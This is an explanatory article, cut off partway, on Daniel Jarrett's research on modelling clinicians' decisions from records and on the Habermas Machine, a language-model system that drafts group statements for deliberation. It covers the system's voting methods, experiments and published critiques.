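# Daniel Jarrett and the Habermas Machine: Modelling Human Decisions and Mediating Group Deliberation with AI

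## Jarrett's career and early work on modelling human decisions

Daniel Jarrett is a machine learning researcher who studies how people make decisions and how software can help them decide. With eleven co-authors, Jarrett published a 2024 paper in *Science* on the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that turns the private opinions of a group into a statement its members are likely to endorse. Before that, Jarrett spent several years at the University of Cambridge researching what can be learned about people from records of their choices, with much of the work using medical data.

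On a personal web page, Jarrett (2023) lists a bachelor's degree in economics from Princeton, a master's in computer science from Oxford, and work in investment banking, economic research and software engineering. Jarrett completed a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge under Mihaela van der Schaar, with a 2023 thesis titled *Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Decision Support*. While finishing the doctorate, Jarrett interned at Google DeepMind, studying how learning systems explore unfamiliar environments, then joined the company full time as a research scientist in April 2023. A 2023 workshop paper, with Jarrett and M. Pîslar as joint first authors, is about digital representatives, which are language models trained to write what a particular person would have written in a group decision.

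Most of the Cambridge papers deal with records that unfold over time, such as a patient's successive test results and treatments. In *Time-series Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Yoon, Jarrett and van der Schaar present TimeGAN, a method for producing realistic artificial records of this kind. Jinsung Yoon and Jarrett share first authorship. A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other, one to make fakes and the other to spot them. This training alone does not ensure that each step in a sequence follows plausibly from the one before, so TimeGAN adds a compressed representation of the data and two training signals. One rewards the system for rebuilding real sequences from their compressed form, and the other for getting each next step right. In *Time Series Synthesis using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Dannenberg, Chen and colleagues at TU Delft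 got results similar to the original ones, but only after fixing several problems in the released code.

### Copying recorded decisions

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action. A doctor who orders a brain scan whenever a patient's memory scores drop is following a policy. A policy can also be a neural network that takes in the scores and outputs a probability of ordering the scan. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats this as a classification problem and predicts what the doctor did from what the doctor saw. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals, expressed as a numerical reward, that would make the recorded behaviour look optimal. A learner can then use those goals to choose its own actions.

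A well-known weakness of cloning is that a small mistake can put the cloned policy in a situation its training data never covered, where it has nothing to copy. *SR-Reward* (2025) attributes this to the way cloning matches only the expert's actions, whereas "distribution matching" methods also match the states the expert tends to reach. Cloning can also fail when the expert saw something that the record leaves out, and medical records surely omit much of what doctors notice. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a driving example in which the braking of the car in front is a hidden influence, so the clone is not guaranteed to perform as well as the driver.

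Distribution matching normally requires the learner to try out its policy and see where it ends up, which nobody can do with patients in intensive care. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, wanted the same benefit from logged data alone. Their method exploits some slack in an ordinary policy network. For each state s the network gives every action a a score f(s, a), then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all the scores in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores is free to carry other information. The authors use it to define an energy, −log Σₐ exp f(s, a), which is low for states that the model considers common. The training loss is then:

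loss = average of −log π(a | s) over the logged data + (average energy of logged states − average energy of states sampled from the model)

The part before the plus sign is plain cloning. The bracketed term lowers the energy of states in the log and raises the energy of states the model generates. On intensive-care records, where the policy had to predict the use of antibiotics and ventilators, the method matched the doctor's action 72.0% of the time, compared with 69.6% for cloning. In simulated control tasks, it did about as well as competing methods or better, with the clearest gains when there were few demonstrations.

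States sampled from the model may have nothing to do with the states the policy would actually reach, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*. The states a policy reaches depend on how the world responds to it, and the energy formula does not include those responses. In their simplest example, an agent can never leave its starting state, yet the model can still assign equal probability to every state. They also construct a two-state case in which the extra term pushes a learner that already copies the expert perfectly away from the expert's policy. More data would not help, and plain cloning does not have this flaw.

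The fourth reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, had already noticed part of this problem. The reviewer disputed a lemma that equated the modelled state distribution with the real one, and thought that the large network in the experiments made cloning overfit and look worse than it is. NeurIPS's meta-review (2020) made acceptance conditional on a correction. In the corrected version, the authors concede that the policy and the state distribution are "no longer coupled in terms of rollout dynamics", and after the critique appeared they published a blog post acknowledging the notational issue. The method still provides a modest extra training signal that helped in their own tests, but it lacks the guarantee that "distribution matching" suggests. The later paper *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation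 Learning* (2024) avoids matching long-run state distributions and reports results equal to or much better than those of rival methods on standard control tasks.

A hospital would learn little about why its doctors act as they do from a model that only copied their decisions, even perfectly. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2021) fitted a model with two parts that people can interpret. A belief update describes how each test result changes the probabilities the doctor assigns to normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Decision boundaries then separate the beliefs at which the doctor tends to order an MRI scan from those at which the doctor tends not to. The update is meant to capture the doctor's apparent beliefs, even when they are wrong. To check this, the team simulated a doctor who underestimates how often a test misses disease. Their method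 correctly found that this doctor declares a patient healthy at about 90% confidence, while another method, which first estimated the test's true error rates, put the threshold near 70%.

The real data came from six-monthly visits by 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research database. According to the model, 6.5% of patients got a revealing scan later than they should have, and 19% of scans may have been unnecessary. All nine clinicians in a small survey preferred the belief trajectories to the raw history of tests and actions, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts who gets a scan, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the readable model scored 0.60 and a black-box clone 0.61. The readable model was therefore almost as accurate as the clone, but neither predicted the doctors' decisions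 well, so the late and unnecessary scans are better read as cases to look into than as a count of errors.

### Inverse decision modelling

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) turned this approach into a general framework in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, to which Jarrett and Alihan Hüyük contributed equally. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers what a person wants by assuming that they pursue it more or less perfectly. In medicine, however, an investigator can often say roughly how valuable a correct diagnosis is and how harmful a wrong one is, and wants to know how doctors' actual decisions depart from the ideal. Inverse decision modelling describes behaviour by these departures.

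The framework starts with a planner, F, which takes a set of parameters (goals, patience, biases, knowledge of the world) and produces behaviour, meaning a probability distribution over whole histories of observations and actions. An inverse planner, G, works backwards from observed behaviour to the parameters that appear to have produced it. This is impossible without further assumptions, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. A chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well, and an observer cannot tell which from the moves alone. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the player plays well.

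Jarrett and colleagues allow a middle ground by splitting the parameters into normative ones, which the investigator fixes, and descriptive ones, which G infers. If the reward is the only descriptive parameter, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If the investigator instead fixes the reward and G infers the biases, the investigator can estimate how far, and in what way, a doctor seems to fall short of the goal they should be pursuing.

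Applying G and then F, written F∘G, yields the finished model:

modelled behaviour = F(G(observed behaviour))

The paper calls this a projection, in the geometric sense. It maps what the person did onto the set of behaviours that the chosen parameters can express. Anything the parameters can't express, such as a doctor's fatigue, is either left out or mistaken for something else, so the result depends heavily on which parameters the investigator picks.

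The paper's main example uses parameters for bounded rationality, the idea that people pursue their goals with limited knowledge and limited capacity to process information. The agent still seeks reward, but it pays an information cost for departing from its default actions, from a neutral view of how the world works, and from its prior expectations about what it will come to believe. The best policy under those costs is:

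π(u | z) = π₀(u) · exp(Q(z, u) / α) / Z(z)

Here u is an action and z is the agent's current belief. π₀(u) is the probability of the action by default, for instance under a clinical guideline. Q(z, u) is the long-run value the agent expects from the action, including information costs, and Z(z) scales the probabilities so they add up to one. Suppose two actions are equally likely by default and one is worth two points more. The agent is about seven times as likely to take the better action when α = 1, but only about 1.2 times as likely when α = 10.

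A formula of the same shape, with β in place of α, governs what the agent believes about the world. It reweights the possible accounts of how tests and diseases behave, and a small positive β shifts the weight towards accounts that promise the agent a good result. A third parameter, η, sets the price of surprise. The readable quantities are the inverses:

| Quantity | Close to zero | Large and positive |
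|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, 1/α | The agent sticks to its default actions | The agent always takes the most valuable action |
| Optimism, 1/β | The agent's view of the world is neutral | The agent believes whatever promises the best outcome |
| Adaptivity, 1/η | The agent cannot tolerate surprise | The agent adapts its beliefs freely to new evidence |

The inverses can also be negative. A negative 1/β, for example, describes a pessimist.

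A simulated diagnosis shows why it helps to keep these apart. Half the patients have the disease. Each test deducts 1 point and is right 70% of the time, whether or not the patient is diseased. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 36. By Bayes' rule, each positive test multiplies the odds of disease by 7/3, so the estimated probability of disease rises from 50% to 70% after one positive test, 84% after two and 93% after three. At 84%, declaring the patient diseased is worth about 2.9 points on average, while testing again is worth about 3.2 with the paper's discount factor of 0.95. A neutral, adaptive agent therefore waits for a third positive result, but the difference is small enough that it does not take a large distortion to reverse the decision.

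Jarrett and colleagues built two agents that both stop after two positive tests. One is over-optimistic and becomes too sure too soon, because it treats the tests as more informative than they are. The other reads the evidence correctly but settles for less certainty because it adapts poorly. The two behave in much the same way, and inverse reinforcement learning in effect can't tell them apart. It can explain early stopping only as a sign that the agent minds mistakes less than it should. Its estimates of the ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the reward for a right one are −2.70 ± 0.31 for the over-optimistic agent and −2.60 ± 0.29 for the other, while the true ratio is −3.60. With the reward held at its true value, the new method does tell the agents apart, assigning a low β to the over-optimistic agent and a high η to the other.

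This matters for anyone hoping to improve decisions because the remedies differ. The optimist needs better information about the test, while the other agent needs a stricter threshold. However, the simulation favoured the method in two ways that cannot be assumed with real doctors. The simulated agents came from the same family of models that the method then fitted to them, and the investigators knew the reward because they had set it.

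For the real-data illustration, the team returned to the 1,737 Alzheimer's patients. β was 3.86 across all of them, but about 602 for patients with the ApoE4 gene variant, a known risk factor, about 921 for women, and about 2,265 for patients over 75. Optimism is 1/β, so a larger β means a doctor is closer to neutral. The team took this to mean that clinicians are mildly optimistic in general and much less so with patients they know to be at risk, which fits prevailing medical knowledge. The differences among the three risk groups probably mean little, since 1/602 and 1/2,265 are both close to zero.

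The estimates also depend on a scoring rule that the researchers wrote themselves, in which a scan subtracts 1 point and reaching 90% certainty adds 2.5. A different rule could presumably produce a different β from the same records. Jarrett and colleagues call the parameters an "as-if" interpretation and don't claim to describe how clinicians actually think. They also leave open how far such parameters are identifiable, that is, whether the data can determine a single set of values. Even complete knowledge of someone's policy in a single environment can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by certain changes that leave the best policy the same, and each additional bias to infer means that more has to be determined from the same data.

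### Deciding when to ask an expert

In *Online Decision Mediation*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2022) study software that mediates between a fallible person and an expert. For example, when a junior doctor proposes a diagnosis, the software can accept it, intervene with its own diagnosis, or request a senior doctor's opinion. Accepting carries no immediate penalty, but the junior doctor may be wrong. Intervening adds a small penalty for the inconvenience (0.1 in the main experiments, where a wrong decision counts as 1), and the software may be wrong. Requesting the senior doctor's opinion removes the risk of error but carries a larger penalty than intervening.

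The mediator starts almost from scratch and learns the right answer only when it requests one from the expert, which carries a penalty. A greedy mediator, which picks whichever option has the lowest estimated penalty at the moment, can fail to make requests about a kind of patient its model is confidently wrong about, so the mistake is never corrected. The usual remedy in machine learning is to try options at random now and then, but most of those trials would be wasted here because accepting and intervening reveal nothing. The paper's method, UMPIRE, instead reduces the penalty for a request according to how much the expert's answer is likely to reduce the model's uncertainty. This reduction encourages requests early on and shrinks as the model improves, so the mediator ends up behaving greedily once that is the right thing to do.

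The team compared UMPIRE with other methods on six tasks, including the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and cystic fibrosis, and UMPIRE accumulated the least avoidable loss. Over 2,000 rounds of the Alzheimer's task, it let through an average of 90 wrong human diagnoses. The researchers tuned a competing method to consult the expert as often as UMPIRE did, and it let through 128, so UMPIRE's advantage came from better choices about which patients to ask about.

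The researchers simulated junior doctors' mistakes rather than studying real doctors. They altered the correct answer at random, with a probability of one half in the main experiments, whereas real doctors tend to go wrong on the same hard cases that would also trouble a model. The researchers acknowledge that the framework does not consider whether people would follow the mediator's advice. It also assumes that the expert's answer is correct. People who disagree about a political question have no such expert to consult, and a mediator has only the participants' opinions to work from.

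## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine uses those opinions to draft a group statement, a short text on behalf of everyone. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system and its tests in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker are equal first authors, and Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick supervised the work. The paper credits Jarrett, the third author, with visualisation, part of the original draft and, along with nine colleagues, methodology. It does not list Jarrett among those who conceived the project or ran the experiments, and Jarrett was not an author of the 2022 paper that introduced a forerunner of the system.

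The machine is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge in the public sphere when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. The machine is also meant to bring about agreement through an exchange of reasons, although its users never communicate directly.

### A fifteen-minute round

A round covers one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and lasts about 15 minutes. Groups usually have five members. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, and most give both a position and a reason for it. The machine uses all the opinions to write several candidate statements. There are normally four, according to *habermas machine*, a forum explainer that draws on the paper's supplementary material. Participants rate how much they agree with each statement and how well argued it is, then rank the statements.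 A voting rule selects the winner from the rankings.

Everyone then sees the winning statement and writes a critique of it, again in private. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winning statement to write new statements, which participants rate and rank. Finally, participants choose between the winners of the two votes. A session covers three questions in about an hour. Participants know that an algorithm writes the statements.

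This is caucus mediation, in which the mediator hears each party privately and the parties do not talk to each other. It keeps a forceful speaker from dominating the group and reduces the pressure to say what others want to hear. Tessler and colleagues concede that it also removes tone, gesture and the chance to get to know the other participants. Participants also depend heavily on the mediator, because they learn what the others think only through the group statements.

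The explainer reproduces a session on compulsory voting. The first winning statement was mainly against compulsion. It also suggested that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which no participant had proposed, so the machine can evidently do more than summarise what people wrote. The revised statements changed only minor details. By the end, four of the five members held that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

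### Drafts, predictions and a simulated vote

The machine consists of two language models and a rule for counting votes. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, which the researchers trained further on data from earlier sessions. The larger one has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It reads the question and everyone's opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. The smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the personalised reward model. It reads one person's opinion and one candidate at a time and scores how much that person is likely to agree. Sorting a person's 16 scores gives a predicted ranking of the candidates.

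To train the reward model, the researchers collected real rankings from participants and broke them into pairs. A ranking of four statements yields six pairs. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores:

P(person prefers statement i to statement j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the person's scores for the two statements. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a 69% chance that the person prefers the first statement, and so do scores of 11.2 and 10.4, because only the difference between the scores matters.

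The 16 drafts all come from one model and one set of opinions, so some of them are likely to be near-copies of each other. Under a rule that counts only first choices, near-copies split the vote. Suppose that five people rank two almost identical statements, A1 and A2, and a rival, B:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A1, then A2, then B |
| 1 | A2, then A1, then B |
| 2 | B, then A1, then A2 |

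If only first choices count, A1 and B tie with two votes each, even though three of the five people prefer both versions of A to B. The Schulze method avoids this by comparing candidates in pairs. A1 beats A2 by 4–1 and B by 3–2, so A1 wins.

Sometimes no candidate beats all the others, because the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The Schulze method then compares chains of pairwise wins, measuring each chain's strength by its weakest win. It elects a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. Another reason for choosing this method, according to the explainer, is its resistance to strategic voting.

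Each simulated election produces one statement, so the machine repeats the whole procedure to give participants several to choose from. The participants then rank these statements, and the machine uses the Schulze method again to pick the winner. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the simulated elections rely on preferences the machine infers without asking people for them. It also notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight where a group disagrees. The number of drafts the machine generates can also be changed, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives 32 as an example.

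The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. Chinchilla had generated the questions from 175 handwritten examples, mostly on British public policy, and the researchers removed unsuitable questions. According to the explainer, the generative model was trained in three rounds, each with new participants living in Britain. In each round it learned from statements, in effect its own earlier output, that participants had given an average quality rating above 5 out of 7.

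### From approval scores to rankings

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built the forerunner. It too had a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that wrote 16 candidates and a reward model that scored them for each person. It had no critique phase, and it chose the winner with a social welfare function, a formula from economics that combines the wellbeing of individuals into one number for the group:

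W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted approval of person i, n is the number of people and α sets how much the formula penalises inequality. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, which the paper calls utilitarian. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the least satisfied person matters. This extreme is called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. (At α = 1 the formula above breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

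Suppose one statement would get approval scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 from five people, and another would get 4.5 from each of them. The utilitarian rule picks the first, which has the higher average, 5. The Rawlsian rule picks the second, because its lowest score is 4.5 rather than 1.

In a randomly chosen example from the paper, three people answered a question about lowering speed limits. Two were mostly content with the current limits, while the third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The machine wrote that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement near schools should be stricter and that people should learn more about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included some of the third person's reasons but not the lower limits they wanted.

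Participants preferred the forerunner's statements to those of models that were only prompted more than 70% of the time. To check whether the statements depended on the group's opinions or would have pleased anyone, Bakker and colleagues left some people's opinions out of the input without telling them. Those people agreed with the result about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The system seemed to respond to what particular people had written, although the researchers could not say exactly why participants liked its statements.

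The welfare formula assumes that one person's approval score is comparable with another's, a strong assumption that the team made "for simplicity". The reward model gives little reason to believe this, because it too learned from pairwise choices, which depend only on the gaps between one person's scores. Adding 10 to all of that person's scores would leave every prediction about their choices unchanged, yet the Rawlsian rule might no longer treat them as the least satisfied. An ordinary average avoids this problem, but it gives more influence to people whose choices the model predicts confidently, since their scores lie further apart, even though they do not necessarily care more.

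Rankings avoid the comparison between people. Each person has one ballot of equal weight, and overstating a dislike cannot make it count for more. But a ballot does not record how strongly anyone feels. In the example with scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, four of the five people rank the first statement above the second, so the Schulze method elects it, however much the fifth person hates it. In the earlier experiments, Bakker and colleagues had found no reliable difference between the welfare functions in either the average agreement or the agreement of the least satisfied member.

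### Tuned and prompted models

A simpler way to build such a machine is to prompt a general-purpose language model for each step, with no special training. Google DeepMind has published code that does this. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues found that their tuned Chinchilla system outperformed a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more modern Google model. According to *habermas machine*, the test compared how well the models predicted people's rankings, so it is weaker evidence about which would write better statements. The researchers gave Gemini the question and one person's opinion. They ranked the candidate statements by the probability Gemini assigned to their wording, and also asked it to rank them directly. With both methods, Gemini predicted rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model.

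A small model with the right data thus beat a much larger one without it. Both models are now old, so the result does not show how well a current one would do with only a prompt. Tessler and colleagues expected a larger fine-tuned model to outperform their system.

Blair and Larson (2025) propose an alternative in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They object that the Habermas Machine holds its vote only after an opaque model has written all the candidate statements, which gives the model considerable control over the agenda. Their method builds fairness into the writing by constructing a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and searching for wording that suits the least satisfied person.

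To estimate satisfaction, they prompt Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, with one person's opinion. They then measure how unexpected the model finds the group statement. This measure is called perplexity, and a lower value is supposed to mean a better fit. They compared their two search methods with three others on three questions from the Habermas Machine's own data:

| Method | Average perplexity for the least satisfied person |
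|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial statements at each step | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead, which checks four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt by prompting Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

Both versions of the Habermas Machine come last, but the test favours the other three methods, which, unlike the Habermas Machine, choose their wording by the measure used to score them. Llama also wrote every statement except the original machine's, and Blair and Larson suggest that this may explain the original's high perplexity. No participants rated the statements. When the researchers checked a similar measure against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, they called the correlation "somewhat low". The table does not show which method's statements people would prefer, but the researchers' point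 about who controls the agenda stands without it.

### Simulating the participants

Testing a mediator on people is slow and expensive. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), which began as the 2023 workshop paper, explores whether language models could take the participants' place in simulations. These digital representatives write the participants' critiques.

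The researchers argue that exact copying, in which a representative writes every possible critique with the same probability as the person would, is both too strong and too weak a standard. It is too strong because some of what people write makes no difference. If the mediator would produce the same statement whether a critique called a tax "too severe" or "too harsh", the representative does not need to get the adjective right. It is too weak because real copies are imperfect, and small errors can build up as the mediator responds to them.

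Their own standard looks at where the process ends up. A payoff is how much a participant values the final statement, and a good representative keeps this gap small:

gap = difference between (expected payoffs with the real participants) and (expected payoffs with the representatives)

If there are several possible mediators, the largest gap counts. Jarrett and colleagues prove that an exact copy always meets the standard, and that other representatives can also meet it when part of what people write has no effect on payoffs. Different behaviour can then lead to the same outcome, which makes modelling easier. Inverse decision modelling has the reverse ambiguity, in that different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

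The data covered 2,290 participants and 1,662 episodes, in each of which a group discussed one question. The team fine-tuned Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, then tested them on people and questions that were not in the training set. Each model received the question, the person's opinion and the draft group statement. It also received the person's writing on other questions, which helped much more than demographic details such as age, region and past vote.

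One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The tuned 1-billion-parameter model generated only a statement of agreement with the draft and praise for how well it captured the nuances. The tuned 30-billion-parameter model also generated a statement of agreement, but included the caveat that the tax should not be so severe that people leave.

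The models learned to copy words through ordinary imitation learning, although the researchers cared about outcomes. Unlike in Jarrett's medical work, the team could test what the models had learned. They ran the mediator again with the artificial critiques and compared the new group statement with the one it had produced from the real critiques.

Whether they replaced one member of a group or all of them, untuned representatives lowered the payoffs significantly, while tuned ones lowered them little or not at all. The team also used PaLM 2, a much larger language model, to compare the resulting statements. When one member was replaced, PaLM 2 rated the statements about equally well regardless of which representative was used. When everyone was replaced, the ratings depended far more on the representative, and the tuned 30-billion-parameter model did notably better than the others.

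Replacing one person may be an easy test. The researchers observed that the mediator disregards outlier critiques, so a poor imitation of one person would often do little harm. Disregarding these critiques could be a problem for real participants, because an outlier critique may come from the one person the draft has failed to represent.

The payoffs were estimates, made by a 1-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, of how much each participant would agree with the statements that the representatives had helped to produce. No participant judged those statements. The representatives wrote only critiques and still relied on a real opinion from each person. Jarrett and colleagues intend them for simulation, so that designers can refine a mediator cheaply before using it, and not as substitutes for people in actual decisions. They add that anyone who uses simulations to improve a system must still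 evaluate the result with real people.

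## What the experiments found and how far they reach

Most of the evidence about the Habermas Machine comes from seven experiments that Tessler and colleagues ran between January and August 2023 with adults living in the UK. The researchers registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance, and recruited most participants through an online crowdsourcing platform.

### Comparison with human mediators

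To compare the machine with people, the researchers divided 439 participants into 75 groups of about six and picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about 50% of their base pay if the group liked their statements best. In each of four rounds, the other members compared one statement by the mediator with one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated their quality higher.

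This is a modest win over amateur mediators. A professional would normally ask the parties questions, hear their objections and try again, but these mediators had only the written opinions, and the experiment had no critique phase. The machine was also much faster, producing statements in seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had encouraged the mediators to write longer ones. Length affected the rankings and the agreement and quality ratings. After controlling for length, Tessler and colleagues still found that people agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. They do not report the same result for the rankings or quality ratings, so length may account for part of the 56%.

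Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, rated the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarising. The one-page summary published with the paper nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's gains. The result about the writer's own opinion comes closest to supporting this, but a statement that leaves out its writer's opinion may also leave out the opinions of people in the group.

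Participants may also have trusted the machine for the wrong reasons. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply in which the academics Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may have thought the process objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their further point that different voting rules can produce very different winners from the same inputs. Misplaced trust would presumably raise the ratings of all the machine's statements, so it casts more doubt on how strongly people agreed with them than on comparisons between two versions of the machine.

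*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI and human mediators on a different task, settling disputes that either side could walk away from. With an AI mediator, 26 of 55 disputes ended in a walk-away (47.3%), compared with 29 of 50 with a human mediator (58.0%). A gap of this size could easily arise by chance in so few disputes. The evidence that the AI mediator's messages calmed people down was stronger. The average intensity of negative emotions fell from 0.24 before a message to 0.18 after it, while human mediators had no significant effect.

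### What makes people endorse a statement

Three further cohorts, totalling 1,692 people in 349 groups, went through the full procedure, including critiques. When they chose between the first winning statement and the revised one, they picked the revised one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They may have favoured it partly because they had seen it more recently and put more work into it, as people tend to value what they have worked for.

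The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked new statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. People saw both kinds of statement at the same stage, after the same effort, and preferred those that drew on the critiques. The preference held when the researchers controlled for length. This is among the most convincing results in the study, because the two versions differed only in whether they used the critiques. It does not show whether a human mediator would benefit as much from critiques.

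In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, members of the same team report that the simulated election contributed more than any other component to how strongly people endorsed the statements. Blair and Larson found no such benefit in their rebuilt version. If the election helped, results should have improved as candidate statements were added, because with only one there is nothing to elect. Instead, the average perplexity for the least satisfied person, computed with the language model Gemma (lower is better), was 15.54 with one candidate, 15.55 with 50, and higher at every number in between. However, the rebuilt machine used prompted models, without the thousands of real rankings that trained the original reward model. If it predicted people's votes poorly, its election would not be expected to help much.

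A machine that seeks approval might also learn to be vague, so that everyone can read their own view into the result. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, looked for this in the study's public data. (Bakker is a co-author.) They treat a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in particular cases. A statement that "employers should pay fairly" might leave readers divided over whether a certain wage is acceptable. Each case gets a score:

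disagreement = 4 · x̄ · (1 − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average judgement, from 0 to 1, that the statement permits the case. An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36 and full agreement scores 0. The statement's ambiguity is the average of these scores over all the cases.

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguity to help groups agree. They analysed about 70 machine-written statements on each of eight topics, keeping only groups that had members on both sides at the start. The more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, so ambiguity seemed to weaken support. The amount of disagreement hardly changed.

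The raters in this analysis were language models playing different stakeholders. In a test on American university speech policies, their ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with those of real people. The researchers did not check the models' scores against people's scores for the Habermas Machine's statements, and they did not control for statement length. They also compared the machine's statements only with one another, so all of the statements could still be vaguer than what a person would write.

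### Whether groups became less divided

Group agreement is the difference in percentage points between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. If four people support a tax and one opposes it, the shares are 80% and 20%, so group agreement is 60 points. A three-to-two split gives 20 points, and a unanimous group gives 100.

Participants stated their positions before the first discussion and after the last. In the three main cohorts, group agreement rose by an average of 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. A group that moves from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split gains 40 points, so the average would rise by 8 points if one discussion in five produced that shift and the rest produced no change. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

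Unanimity here means that everyone is on the same side. A move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" affects the measure as much as a move from one extreme to the other, but softening from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" does not affect it. In surveys after each round, participants reported no change in their view 60.3% of the time and a move towards the group's opinion 30.1% of the time. Even so, two-thirds of the time they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. The before-and-after ratings came from the same session of about an hour, so they do not show whether the changes lasted.

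To check whether people had changed their views simply because they learned what the others thought, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate each other's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement did not change. The comparison was slightly uneven because these people wrote no critiques and so engaged less with the issue than those who used the machine.

The human mediators' groups wrote no critiques either, yet an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that a human statement won. Caucus mediation may therefore cause the convergence, whether a person or a machine does the mediating. This evidence is only suggestive, because these groups had also read a statement by the machine, and the analysis covered rounds in which the human mediator had done unusually well.

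None of the seven experiments compared the machine with a live discussion, which may narrow differences more than reading does. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the distance between a group's most extreme opinions shrank during discussion whether or not members had prepared with AI. It shrank by 0.56 points when they had prepared with an AI that guided their reflection, by 0.45 with a static alternative, and by 0.37 in the control condition.

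People may moderate their views even without a group. The working paper *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on contentious American policies. In one, an AI prompted people individually to set out supporting arguments. This moderated extreme positions on a gun regulation related to mental health, compared with reflective writing or AI help with grammar. These participants had no group statement to endorse, so the Habermas Machine's effect could also come partly from writing out and examining an opinion. In the test where people read each other's opinions, they also wrote their own but did not converge, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

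### How much minority opinions count

A mediator could reduce division by pleasing the majority and ignoring the minority, so Tessler and colleagues measured how far the statements leaned towards each side. In the three main cohorts, groups began with some disagreement in 803 of 1,047 rounds.

They used a text embedding, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers, here 768, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they embedded a plain yes, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and a plain no. The line between the two serves as a scale on which any opinion or group statement has a position. With no at 0 and yes at 1, the position is:

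position = (text − no) · (yes − no) / |yes − no|²

The researchers then estimated which mixture of the two sides' opinions best matched the position of the group statement. In simplified form:

statement ≈ w × minority + (1 − w) × majority

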